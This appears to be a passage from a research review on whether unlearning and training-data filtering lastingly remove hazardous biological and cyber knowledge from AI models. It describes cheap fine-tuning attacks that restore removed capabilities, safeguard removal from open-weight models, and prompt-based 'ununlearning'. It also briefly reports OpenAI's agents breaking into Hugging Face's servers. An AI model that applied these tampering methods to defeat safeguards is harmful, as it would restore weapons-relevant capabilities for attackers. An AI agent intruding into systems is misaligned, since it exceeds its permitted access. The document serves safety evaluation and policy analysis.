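| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs ($47–79) | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs ($16–23) |

The ranges reflect how often the researchers tested the models. They tested the largest model on viral sequences at only four points during fine-tuning, which is why its range is wide.

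At 650 million parameters, restoring performance on viral proteins slightly raised the error on other proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. This increase was larger than the change filtering had caused, but far smaller than the improvement on viral proteins.

### Where the $80 comes from

To estimate the computation used in fine-tuning, Maiwald and colleagues used the formula

C = (6N + 12·L·s·d) · D

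where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the fine-tuning data. L is the number of layers, d their width and s the longest sequence the model reads at once. The first term is the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The second covers the work of comparing positions within a sequence, and it overstates that work slightly because most proteins are shorter than the maximum.

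An H100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform at most 989 trillion of these operations per second. Maiwald and colleagues assumed that fine-tuning achieves 34% of that:

0.34 × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.21 exaFLOPs per hour

At 1.21 exaFLOPs an hour, one chip would take about 12 hours to perform 14 exaFLOPs and about 20 hours to perform 24. That would cost between $47 and $79 at $4 an hour.

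Maiwald and colleagues made a similar estimate for O'Brien and colleagues' language model. O'Brien and colleagues reported that four fine-tuning runs took a total of about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer chip than the H100, or 34 chip-hours. Maiwald and colleagues allow about 10 hours for one run that trains every weight, which costs $50 at $5 an hour. They conclude that an attacker could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. The formula's first term gives a similar running time. At six operations per parameter per token, 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens require 12.6 exaFLOPs, or a little over 10 hours on an H100.

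However, full recovery may cost more than the estimated $50, which is the price of the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues ran. Maiwald and colleagues treat that attack's 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still resistant up to that point. Even an attack ten times as long would cost only about $500 in computing time.

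### Harder to undo and still cheap

Maiwald and colleagues write that filtering takes "orders of magnitude more" fine-tuning compute to undo than safeguards added after training, and that anyone with modest resources can undo it. Both statements can be true because undoing most post-training safeguards costs almost nothing. If 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost $50, the few hundred steps that defeat a typical unlearning method cost a dollar or two. A fiftyfold increase is large in relative terms, but it brings the cost to only $50 to $100, which would hardly affect an attacker's budget.

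Teaching a filtered model the missing subject is cheap because the model has already learned almost everything else. A filtered protein model has learned how proteins work in general and only has to learn what is special about viral ones. The protein models were pretrained on about 315 billion tokens, while the longest recovery run used 1.3 billion, or 0.4% as many. Knowledge that is entirely absent from a model's weights can therefore still be added for less than $100.

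This makes the University of Oxford (2025) press release on *Deep Ignorance* look too strong. In it, Casper says that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. O'Brien and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, conceding that 10,000 training steps is not very much in absolute terms and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more.

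O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle. Creating the WMDP questions and the collection of biology papers that goes with them cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that assembling good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. At that price, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computation. Material that is actually dangerous might be harder to assemble than the WMDP material, which is only a proxy for it. But the text a filter removes often comes from the public web, so much of an attacker's cost would be the work of finding and checking it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

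For protein models, this obstacle is much smaller. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of finding data out of their estimate because most of the relevant sequences are already public. They also found that an attacker may not need all of them. When they fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. This recovery was only partial, because the unfiltered model also improved when given the same data and stayed 0.091 ahead.

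Recovery takes more computation as models get larger, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Part of the increase occurs because larger models need more computation for each token. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the computation per token grew 4.1 times, while the total needed to recover sequence prediction grew between three and six times. If the total grew only in proportion to model size, restoring a model 100 times as large as the biggest one tested would take about $8,000 of computing time. This rough, untested extrapolation suggests that size alone would not deter a well-funded attacker.

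Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

The protein study has other limits. The researchers trained each model only once and used a single model design, which is relatively weak on viral proteins. They stopped pretraining at 150,000 steps, while the effect of filtering was still growing; the original models of this type were trained for 500,000. They tested only one attack, fine-tuning all the weights, so one that takes less effort may exist. They also didn't measure whether a restored model would help anyone cause harm. The study shows that an attacker can reverse filtering with little effort in small specialised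 models when the missing data is public, but it doesn't establish how much effort this would take for a large language model, whose missing material may be harder to find.

### Confining the knowledge to removable parts

Filtering also removes the knowledge for people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train a separate model for them, but would have to pay for pretraining again. Gradient routing offers a way to get both models from one training run. The method, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), controls which weights learn from which data to confine a capability to a chosen part of the network, which a developer can later delete.

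Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built a version for hazardous subjects called GRAM. Each layer has a large core and several small modules, one for each subject. The layer's output is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology text, the core and the virology module both process it, and the virology module always learns from it. The shared weights, including the core, learn from only some of these texts. On ordinary text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it. Afterwards, the developer can switch off or delete any module.

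Roland and colleagues used GRAM to train an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. With a module switched off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on filtered data, and it kept its other abilities. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five combinations of subjects, while GRAM needed one. Fine-tuning mostly reversed the unlearning method they tested for comparison, but GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the team trained the two largest sizes only once.

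GRAM did better than filtering when many of the labels were missing. With only half the training data labelled, a filter lets the unlabelled hazardous text through, and the whole model learns from it. The filtered model predicted text on the excluded subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. That would help with the labelling errors that weakened Rathi and Radford's filters, although a model at 60% still knows a lot about the excluded subjects.

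The tampering test was also easy. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect that a larger attack would partly restore the capability even in a filtered model. GRAM also isn't strictly a model that never saw the material, because its shared weights learned from about half of the hazardous batches in the 800-million-parameter experiments. Some of the knowledge could therefore remain after the developer deletes the module. A simpler design avoids this by training the shared model only on filtered data and then training a small add-on for each subject. It matched filtering about as closely as GRAM did when the labels were complete, but it did no better than filtering when labels were missing, and it generally performed worse when several add-ons ran together.

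How much protection such a model gives depends on how the developer releases it. On a closed service, the developer can keep the virology module and switch it on only for approved laboratories. Before releasing the weights openly, the developer would have to delete the module, because anyone who has it can switch it back on without retraining the model. Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether the separation survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They also warn that perhaps no method can cleanly separate a hazardous subject from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

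## Does recoverability defeat the safety claim?

Researchers have restored most of the knowledge that widely used unlearning methods appeared to remove, often with very little data or money. Whether this refutes a developer who calls an unlearned model safe depends on what the developer claimed and which people the claim covers. The argument against the developer runs like this:

1. The developer claims that the model cannot give capability K to actor A.
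2. A can alter the model.
3. Tampering within A's budget restores K.
4. Therefore A can get K from the model, and the claim is false for A.

A developer could reply that its claim covered only the model as released. Recoverability doesn't refute that narrower claim, but the claim is useless to anyone worried about A, who is free to use the altered version.

A better reply is that K means different things in premises 1 and 3. The recovery experiments mostly restored a model's ability to answer test questions, while a safety claim is usually about helping someone build a weapon. A restored test score doesn't prove that the model can help with that. But a developer who cited the drop in the score as evidence of safety can't dismiss a rise in the same score as meaningless.

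The conclusion that the developer's claim is false also does not establish that the model is dangerous.

### How access changes the argument

Premises 2 and 3 depend on how A reaches the model.

| A's access | Can A alter the model? | What the developer can still do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | Screen requests and answers, suspend accounts, change or withdraw the model | Premise 2 fails, though a prompt may still extract K |
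| Fine-tuning service | Partly: A supplies the data and the developer runs the training | All of the above, and test the altered model before A can use it | Premise 2 holds, and premise 3 depends on the developer's checks |
| Stolen weights | Yes | Very little, once the thief has a copy | Both premises probably hold, but for few actors |
| Open weights | Yes, and so can everyone else | Nothing about copies already downloaded | Premise 2 holds for everyone, and premise 3 for most methods that outsiders have tested |

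A developer keeps a great deal of control when users have only chat access. Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports a recent case in which Anthropic banned accounts after finding that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Unlearning adds some protection here, because a user without access to the weights has to find a prompt that brings back the removed capability and avoid being noticed while looking for it.

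A developer that offers fine-tuning has to check the fine-tuned model as well as screen the training data for hazardous material, because the screen would let through the ten unrelated examples that undid RMU.

Against weight theft, the safety claim depends mainly on the developer's security. Anyone who can steal a model from a major AI company can probably also afford to fine-tune it, so unlearning would do little to stop them from recovering the removed capabilities.

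With open weights, A doesn't have to do the tampering and can download a model that someone more capable has already altered. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that models altered with one safeguard-removal tool have been downloaded 13 million times, according to the tool's creator. Those models had lost their refusals, which is different from regaining unlearned knowledge, but a model with restored knowledge could spread in the same way.

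For open-weight models, recoverability therefore defeats any unqualified safety claim that rests on unlearning methods outsiders have broken. It doesn't defeat the claim if users have only chat access, but the developer then has to show that prompts don't bring the capability back.

### If every safeguard can be broken

Developers can fairly object that every safeguard fails against an attacker with enough money and skill. If that alone refuted a safety claim, no developer could make one, so claims should be judged by the cost of breaking the safeguard. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which includes a proposed minimum standard from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares models' safeguards by the cost of finding a jailbreak that works across a whole hazardous subject. It finds that some safeguards are hardened while others fail quickly and cheaply.

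This objection is right, but it changes the claim from "A cannot get K" to "A cannot get K for less than a certain cost". Let b be A's budget, c_tamper the cost of restoring K in this model, and c_elsewhere the cost of the cheapest other way to get K, counting time and skill as well as money. A goes without K only if

b < min(c_tamper, c_elsewhere)

Suppose restoring K costs $50 and the cheapest alternative costs $10,000. The safeguard then keeps K only from people who can't spend $50. A method that raised the cost of restoring K to $5,000 would keep it from many more people. Raising the cost above $10,000 would add no further protection, because an attacker would use the alternative. These figures are invented, but the measured costs of undoing unlearning, and even of undoing data filtering when the data is public, are much closer to $50 than to $10,000.

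The resources an attacker needs also change after release. The developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak it discovers, so attackers have to find another. With an open-weight model, once one attacker has recovered the capability, everyone else can copy the result. A forum post, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, adds that the engineering skill needed for fine-tuning is a fragile barrier when AI companies are trying to build models that automate AI research. If an AI agent can do the engineering, the attacker mostly needs money for computing time and data. A developer who states what resources an attack on an open-weight model requires should therefore expect that requirement to fall, and has no way to raise it again.

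### Who could use a restored capability?

Knowing how to train a language model doesn't teach anyone virology, so it is a mistake to object that someone skilled enough to fine-tune a model may not need its help. Several ways of restoring removed knowledge also require little skill in either field. Compressing a model is routine, and downloading one that someone else has altered is even easier.

The objection is stronger for governments. A state with a weapons programme already employs specialists, so neither unlearning nor its reversal makes much difference to it. Recoverability probably matters most for people between these extremes, who have some money and technical ability but little knowledge of biology.

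Such people may also lack the data needed to teach a model hazardous material. This is an obstacle with a language model trained on filtered data, for which O'Brien and colleagues thought good data might cost tens of thousands of dollars. It is a much weaker obstacle with unlearned models, because the attacks that worked best on them used harmless text or no data at all.

Even an attacker with a fully restored model would be a long way from a weapon. In a 2026 interview, Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, an American policy research organisation, said her team had recently tested a few open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She said removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and within reach of many capable actors. Those safeguards make a model refuse certain questions, so the finding suggests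 that a developer shouldn't count on refusals to hold if unlearning fails, but it doesn't show that unlearning is as easy to reverse.

Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" towards an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She sees technical, operational and motivational barriers along the whole path. But she says that testing how much a model would help from start to finish is very hard, so researchers rely on tests of particular steps.

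Other RAND researchers are less confident in these barriers. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute that attackers' lack of hands-on laboratory know-how is a dependable protection. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents could carry out the first interactions with specialised biological software, which could lower the expertise an attacker needs. First interactions are still far from a working design, and the researchers call for targeted tests of whether agents can design anything.

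The developer's original claim still fails, because a model can give A a capability even if A never gets the materials to use it. A developer who relies on the remaining barriers is instead claiming that K would not help A enough to matter. That claim is reasonable, but a WMDP score cannot support it.

### When other models already offer the capability

Developers of open-weight models often argue that releasing another model adds little risk if similar models are already available. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* concludes that releasing its model is unlikely to add to the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe, because the model performs at or below the level of three comparable open models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares its model with 12 open models and rates its effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

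The argument is strongest when the developer has already tampered with its own model. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described fine-tuning the open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using web browsing in the biology training. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" threshold for biological risk. OpenAI thus accepts premises 2 and 3 and argues that the K an attacker would get is too weak to matter. Its case for release would hold even if every safeguard in the model failed, which makes it much stronger than a case that depends on unlearning.

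But the more convincing the added-risk argument is, the less protection unlearning can add. If people can easily get K from another open model, c_elsewhere is close to zero, and by the formula above unlearning protects almost nobody. If a developer claims both that unlearning made its model much safer and that similar models already offer the same capability, the two claims undermine each other.

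The comparison also carries over other developers' mistakes. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026 in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), and only one met all four of the evaluation approaches they propose. If nobody evaluated the earlier models properly, matching them offers little reassurance. A rule that allowed each new model to be slightly more capable than the last would be worse, because ten seemingly negligible increases of two points add up to 20.

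The added-risk argument also cannot justify releasing the first open model with a new capability. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Publishing the weights of a leading closed model would therefore give attackers its abilities months earlier and leave defenders less time to prepare. In biology, Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If she is right, the argument covers most of today's releases but will fail for the first model that crosses one of those thresholds, when developers would most want unlearning to last.

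### One layer among several

Unlearning may not have to withstand a determined attacker, because it could still stop people who ask out of curiosity or give up after a few failed prompts, while other measures deal with the rest. A RAND report (2026) takes this layered approach, setting out nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, one expands screening of the products and customers involved in making biological agents, three deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response, and two detect misuse and share the warning signs. Guerra expects model safeguards to be of some use against a lone actor, but not against a sophisticated state programme.

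How much protection a second safeguard adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. If two safeguards each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, 1% of attempts get past both. But if the same short round of fine-tuning removes a model's refusals and restores its unlearned knowledge, unlearning adds no protection beyond what refusals provide against anyone who does that fine-tuning.

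Open release also disables several layers of protection at once. A user running a model on private hardware can switch off its filters, and the developer can't monitor the user's requests because it doesn't receive them. Screening of synthetic DNA orders still works, because the attacker has to buy the material whichever model gave the advice. So a developer who defends unlearning as one layer should list the other layers that still work after release.

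Used this way, unlearning is worth having if it barely reduces the model's general ability. On a closed service, it can make misuse harder for anyone who can only chat with the model. On an open-weight model, it protects against misuse by people who run the model exactly as released, but some users run compressed copies in which the unlearning may already have failed.

### When removal works and the capability returns anyway

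Even a perfect unlearning method might not be enough to make a model safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild a lost capability from harmless knowledge. They also suggest that the edit could backfire, since a model that has lost one way of making a dangerous chemical might arrive at another that uses different materials. They give no experiment showing either effect, but both would follow from the models' ability to work out things nobody taught them directly, which is also what makes them useful.

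*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) divides knowledge into axioms, the smallest pieces, and theorems, which combine them. In its example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger completely. The model still knows what "cat", "big" and "striped" mean, so a user can describe a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model would no longer understand zebras.

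They call this ununlearning and express it as

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

where M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning, and X̂ is input about the forbidden subject. With the right text in the prompt, the unlearned model responds much as the original did. No unlearning method can do better than a model that never saw the material, and a model that never saw it has the same weakness.

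Ununlearning gets around premise 2 because A only has to write a prompt. It therefore threatens the claim even when A has only chat access, where the tampering argument failed. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need to filter requests and answers whatever they do to the weights. They expect filters to be limited too, because whether a question is harmful can depend on its context. They also warn that an attacker can learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

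The risk depends on how much the user has to supply. In the tiger example, the user supplies the whole definition, and someone who can write out an entire weapons recipe hardly needs the model. The danger is greater if the model can work out the rest from a small hint. *UnUnlearning* makes its argument without experiments, so it doesn't measure how large the hint has to be. O'Brien and colleagues' test with abstracts in the prompt doesn't measure this either, because the abstracts contained the answers. But a more capable model should need a smaller hint, so removal would protect less as models improve, even if the removal itself is flawless.

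### What removal costs everyone else

Removing a broader range of knowledge makes it harder for a model to rebuild the hazardous capability, but it also harms more legitimate work. This includes medicine and security, since security staff have to understand attacks to stop them.

Safeguards against misuse can also block defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate. According to CBS News, the safeguards on leading closed models had flagged the investigators' work as an attack and blocked it. Those safeguards were not unlearning, but unlearning would have been even less flexible, because a provider can lift a refusal for a customer it has checked but can't get help from a model that lacks the knowledge.

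More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a related argument in a letter that July. They said defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and urged policymakers not to ban open weights. Their argument is a good reason not to remove cybersecurity knowledge from every model. It is less persuasive for biology, where a defender who learns of a threat can't counter it as quickly as a software company can patch a program.

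*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological laboratory tasks, suggests restricting capabilities according to their uses. It recommends blocking everyone from getting help with evading the safety checks on DNA orders, since few people have a good reason to want it. Skills such as designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots could remain available in tiers, with more access for vetted researchers. Guerra also favours managed access, citing the controls that already govern access to human genome data. Both proposals need a provider who can check who is asking, so neither works for open-weight models.

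### What policymakers ask of unlearning

Policymakers have often hoped that unlearning would spare them these choices by removing the dangerous part of a model and leaving the rest. Bogen and colleagues cite the May 2024 interim international report on AI safety, which said that unlearning can help remove capabilities useful for making explosives, biological weapons and chemical weapons. They argue that this expects too much of unlearning, because it has limits that better engineering won't remove.

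They describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it does. First, suppressing an output leaves the training data's effect in the weights. Second, removing the data doesn't guarantee that the output will disappear. Third, the model doesn't fully determine its outputs, because the user's prompt also shapes them. Fourth, an output doesn't determine what someone does with it. Fifth, these edits may damage knowledge that nobody meant to change.

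Removing data from a training set can fail to suppress an output. The image generator CommonCanvas learned only from pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were people's own photographs that happened to show him. Researchers argue that such leftover material would be harder to exclude in chemistry, because a student could derive the formulas of some toxic molecules from an ordinary high school course. Removing the whole course would make the model safer but useless for chemistry.

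The mismatch between outputs and their use matters most for safety. Bogen and colleagues quote a US executive order, since rescinded, about models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make such weapons. Whether a model does that depends partly on who is using it. Someone who already has a recipe may need only one harmless-looking detail about a chemical reaction, or an explanation of a step they don't understand. Unlearning changes the model and can't account for what a particular user already knows. In the argument at the start of this section, K therefore depends partly on A, and no test of the model alone can fully establish premise 1.

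Bogen and colleagues compare the hope for a model that can do "everything but X" to the old mistake of thinking we can build a computer that runs every program except the harmful ones. The computer scientist Ed Felten called this the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". Nobody has found a reliable way to build such a computer. Simple devices such as toasters can't design weapons, but only because they can do so little.

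They also predicted in 2024 that unlearning techniques were unlikely to improve significantly soon. That now looks too pessimistic, since newer methods such as CIR resist fine-tuning much better than RMU did, at least in small models. Their main argument doesn't depend on this prediction, because even a perfect edit to the weights can't change what users put in the prompt or already know.

They advise judges and regulators to expect reasonable best efforts rather than perfect results, and to judge a company by the steps it took. This makes sense for privacy and copyright, where a court can order compensation or a correction if unlearning fails. It fits biological weapons less well, because a single failure could be catastrophic and the developer of an open-weight model cannot correct it afterwards. A developer who made every reasonable effort at unlearning might deserve no blame for the result,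 but the effort alone wouldn't make the model safe to release.

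## What do developers claim and what do the rules require?

Few developers of leading AI models claim to have removed a hazardous capability through unlearning. Developers usually justify a release by pointing to filtered training data, to refusals and monitoring, or to tests suggesting that the model can't significantly help an attacker. The main laws and codes on advanced AI leave the choice of safeguard to the developer, so a company could still offer unlearning as its safeguard. Whether anyone would test the claim depends on the jurisdiction.

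### What developers document

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards (the documents in which developers describe a model's training and tests) for ten leading open-weight models and recorded which of five kinds of safeguard the documents mentioned. To choose the models, they ranked organisations by total downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025, kept the top ten that had released a general-purpose model that year, and took each one's most downloaded model.

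| Safeguard | Models that document it | Detail given |
|---|---|---|
| Curating training data for safety | 6 of 10 | One to three sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3; a paragraph for gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4; a section for Granite 3.3 |
| Tamper-resistant training, grouped with unlearning | 0 of 10 | None |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 | A separate paper on gpt-oss |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 | None |
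| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 of 10 | None |

Even the count of six may overstate how common filtering is, because some of these passages describe safety training later in development, not the removal of hazardous text before pretraining. The documents for the other four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5, mention none of the five safeguards. A developer may use a safeguard without documenting it, and Casper and colleagues didn't assess whether the documented ones work.

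They offer three possible explanations for the gaps: developers don't use these safeguards, they use them without reporting it, or effective versions don't exist yet. For unlearning, a lot of evidence supports the third explanation. Casper and colleagues found that in tests by outsiders, even the best tamper-resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. A developer who knew this would have good reason not to rely on unlearning to make a release safe.

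Developers also have little commercial incentive to improve the methods, according to Casper and colleagues. Özcan and colleagues warn that safeguards built into open-weight models may go unused without stronger incentives or clearer norms for release.

Developers of closed models need unlearning less because they can screen requests and answers and suspend accounts. Some open-weight developers publish screening tools, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, alongside their models, but users can leave them out. The documents for Code World Model and Beam, two open-weight releases discussed earlier, defend release mainly by comparing each model with others already available.

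### A developer's verdict on unlearning

At least one developer has said publicly that unlearning hides knowledge. In November 2026, the Chinese company Z.AI and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, joint guidance on releasing the most capable open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in it that unlearning techniques have been shown to "obfuscate hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". They cite the ten-example attack on RMU and add that users could bring back even fully removed knowledge through the prompt.

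They rank data filtering among the most durable defences but don't consider it complete. They recommend judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. They would assess a closed model as the provider runs it, with its refusals and monitoring in place. A capability that is tolerable in a monitored service could therefore be too dangerous to release in an open-weight model.

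The framework sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed the safeguards or fine-tuned the model for harm, and the developer can publish the weights. A yellow-zone model needs a restricted or staged release, and a red-zone model should not be released. If a model qualifies for the green zone only because of unlearning, its developer would have to show that the unlearning survives tampering. Tse and colleagues say that unlearning with current methods rarely does.

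Their example of a staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, from August 2026. Z.AI's documents for GLM-4.5 didn't mention staging, but for GLM-5.3 the company cited the risk of misuse and first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access through its own service and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging no longer protects the public once the weights are published.

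### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only model in the survey whose developer tampered with it before release. OpenAI also had a safeguard it could have presented as removal. It had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data, reusing filters built for GPT-4o, and had roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets.

To test the effect of reducing the biology data, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing requests, then tested them on biology. On these tests, gpt-oss performed in line with its general ability, so OpenAI detected no substantial effect from the reduction. The comparison is loose because the two models also differ in other ways. OpenAI suggests the result may be somewhat reassuring, because if halving the biology data barely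 weakened the model, adding more might not strengthen it much either.

OpenAI then estimated the worst that an attacker could do. It assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is far larger than the $50 to $100 that may be enough to undo data filtering. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at a task. Rewarding compliance with harmful requests brought the refusal rate close to zero while preserving the model's general abilities. OpenAI then trained the model further, concentrating on biology.

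On a test requiring long written answers about biological threats, the altered model scored above human experts. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure what it knew. The altered model still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had created training data specifically for that skill.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat the closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. The claim in the paper's abstract that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 fits OpenAI's own tests better than the four that SecureBio helped run.

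OpenAI wrote that these findings contributed to its decision to release the model. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI judged that o3 had not reached this level.

The comparison with other open models is cautious in one respect, because OpenAI strengthened only its own model and so probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. The judgement that gpt-oss stays below "High" is less secure. OpenAI set the threshold, decided that o3 was below it, ran most of the tests and made the release decision. It was already treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, so the margin may not have been wide. An attacker can also apply better training methods and tools to the same weights years later, so the result estimates the worst case only as of August 2025.

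Even with these weaknesses, OpenAI's claim is easier to test than a claim that a capability has been removed. Outsiders can download gpt-oss, spend a stated amount on improving it and see whether it crosses the threshold, without having to determine what the weights contain.

### Biological models trained without viruses

Some developers of biological models claim that they excluded certain hazardous material from their training data. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, released in 2025, on DNA sequences but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants and animals, including humans. They supported this choice with tests showing that the model performed poorly on those viruses. For ESM3-open, the openly released version of a protein model, EvolutionaryScale left out viral proteins and sequences linked to a US government list of dangerous pathogens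 and toxins.

These claims are about the training data, so they are easier to check than claims about a model's weights. If a developer publishes the dataset, an outsider can search it for the excluded viruses, but can't search the weights for unlearned knowledge in the same way.

Even when a developer's claim about the training data is correct, fine-tuning can change what the model is able to do. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and it improved more than a version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, so extra training on viral DNA alone does not explain the gain.

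The altered model could also weakly identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, although the fine-tuning data contained no sequences from that virus. It scored 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The model had partly recovered a relevant skill, but was well short of being able to design a dangerous virus. Maiwald and colleagues' later work on protein models suggests that fuller recovery can also take few resources. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open can accurately say what they left out of the training data, but not that the models will stay incapable after release.

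### What the expert reports conclude

Two international reports from 2026 treat unlearning as useful but unreliable. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has more than 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel that over 30 countries and international organisations helped to nominate. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that unlearning can make models substantially safer, though some legitimate uses are lost. They caution that current methods can fail under pressure and damage other abilities, and that making open-weight models resist harmful fine-tuning has so far been difficult.

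This is much more guarded than the interim report of May 2024, which presented unlearning as a way to help remove weapons-related capabilities. But the wording is still loose. In its table of safeguards, the 2026 report describes unlearning as training meant to "suppress" harmful capabilities, then calls it a targeted way of "removing" them. A developer could quote the second description to claim removal when only a claim of suppression is justified.

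The report's account of gpt-oss could similarly mislead readers into thinking that safeguards kept altered versions of the model below OpenAI's threshold. It lists training against tampering, data filtering and defences against jailbreaks, then notes that OpenAI used "some of these techniques" and found that altered versions stayed below the threshold. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the altered model stayed below it because it wasn't capable enough. OpenAI's training eliminated the refusals, its data reduction had no substantial effect, and the survey found no mention of tamper-resistant training in the gpt-oss documents.

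The report notes that hosting sites can take down copies of a released open-weight model, which hinders casual users, but a motivated person can find the model elsewhere. It identifies the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues also warn in the report that filtering may affect beneficial capabilities, while Tse and colleagues report no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. Both can be right, since a model trained without virology might do just as well at mathematics and still be less useful to a vaccine researcher.

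The second report, the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), was published in July. It drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. It lists tamper-resistant unlearning as a research priority for biological and chemical security, along with tests to confirm that nobody can easily train the dangerous knowledge back in. It describes curating training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

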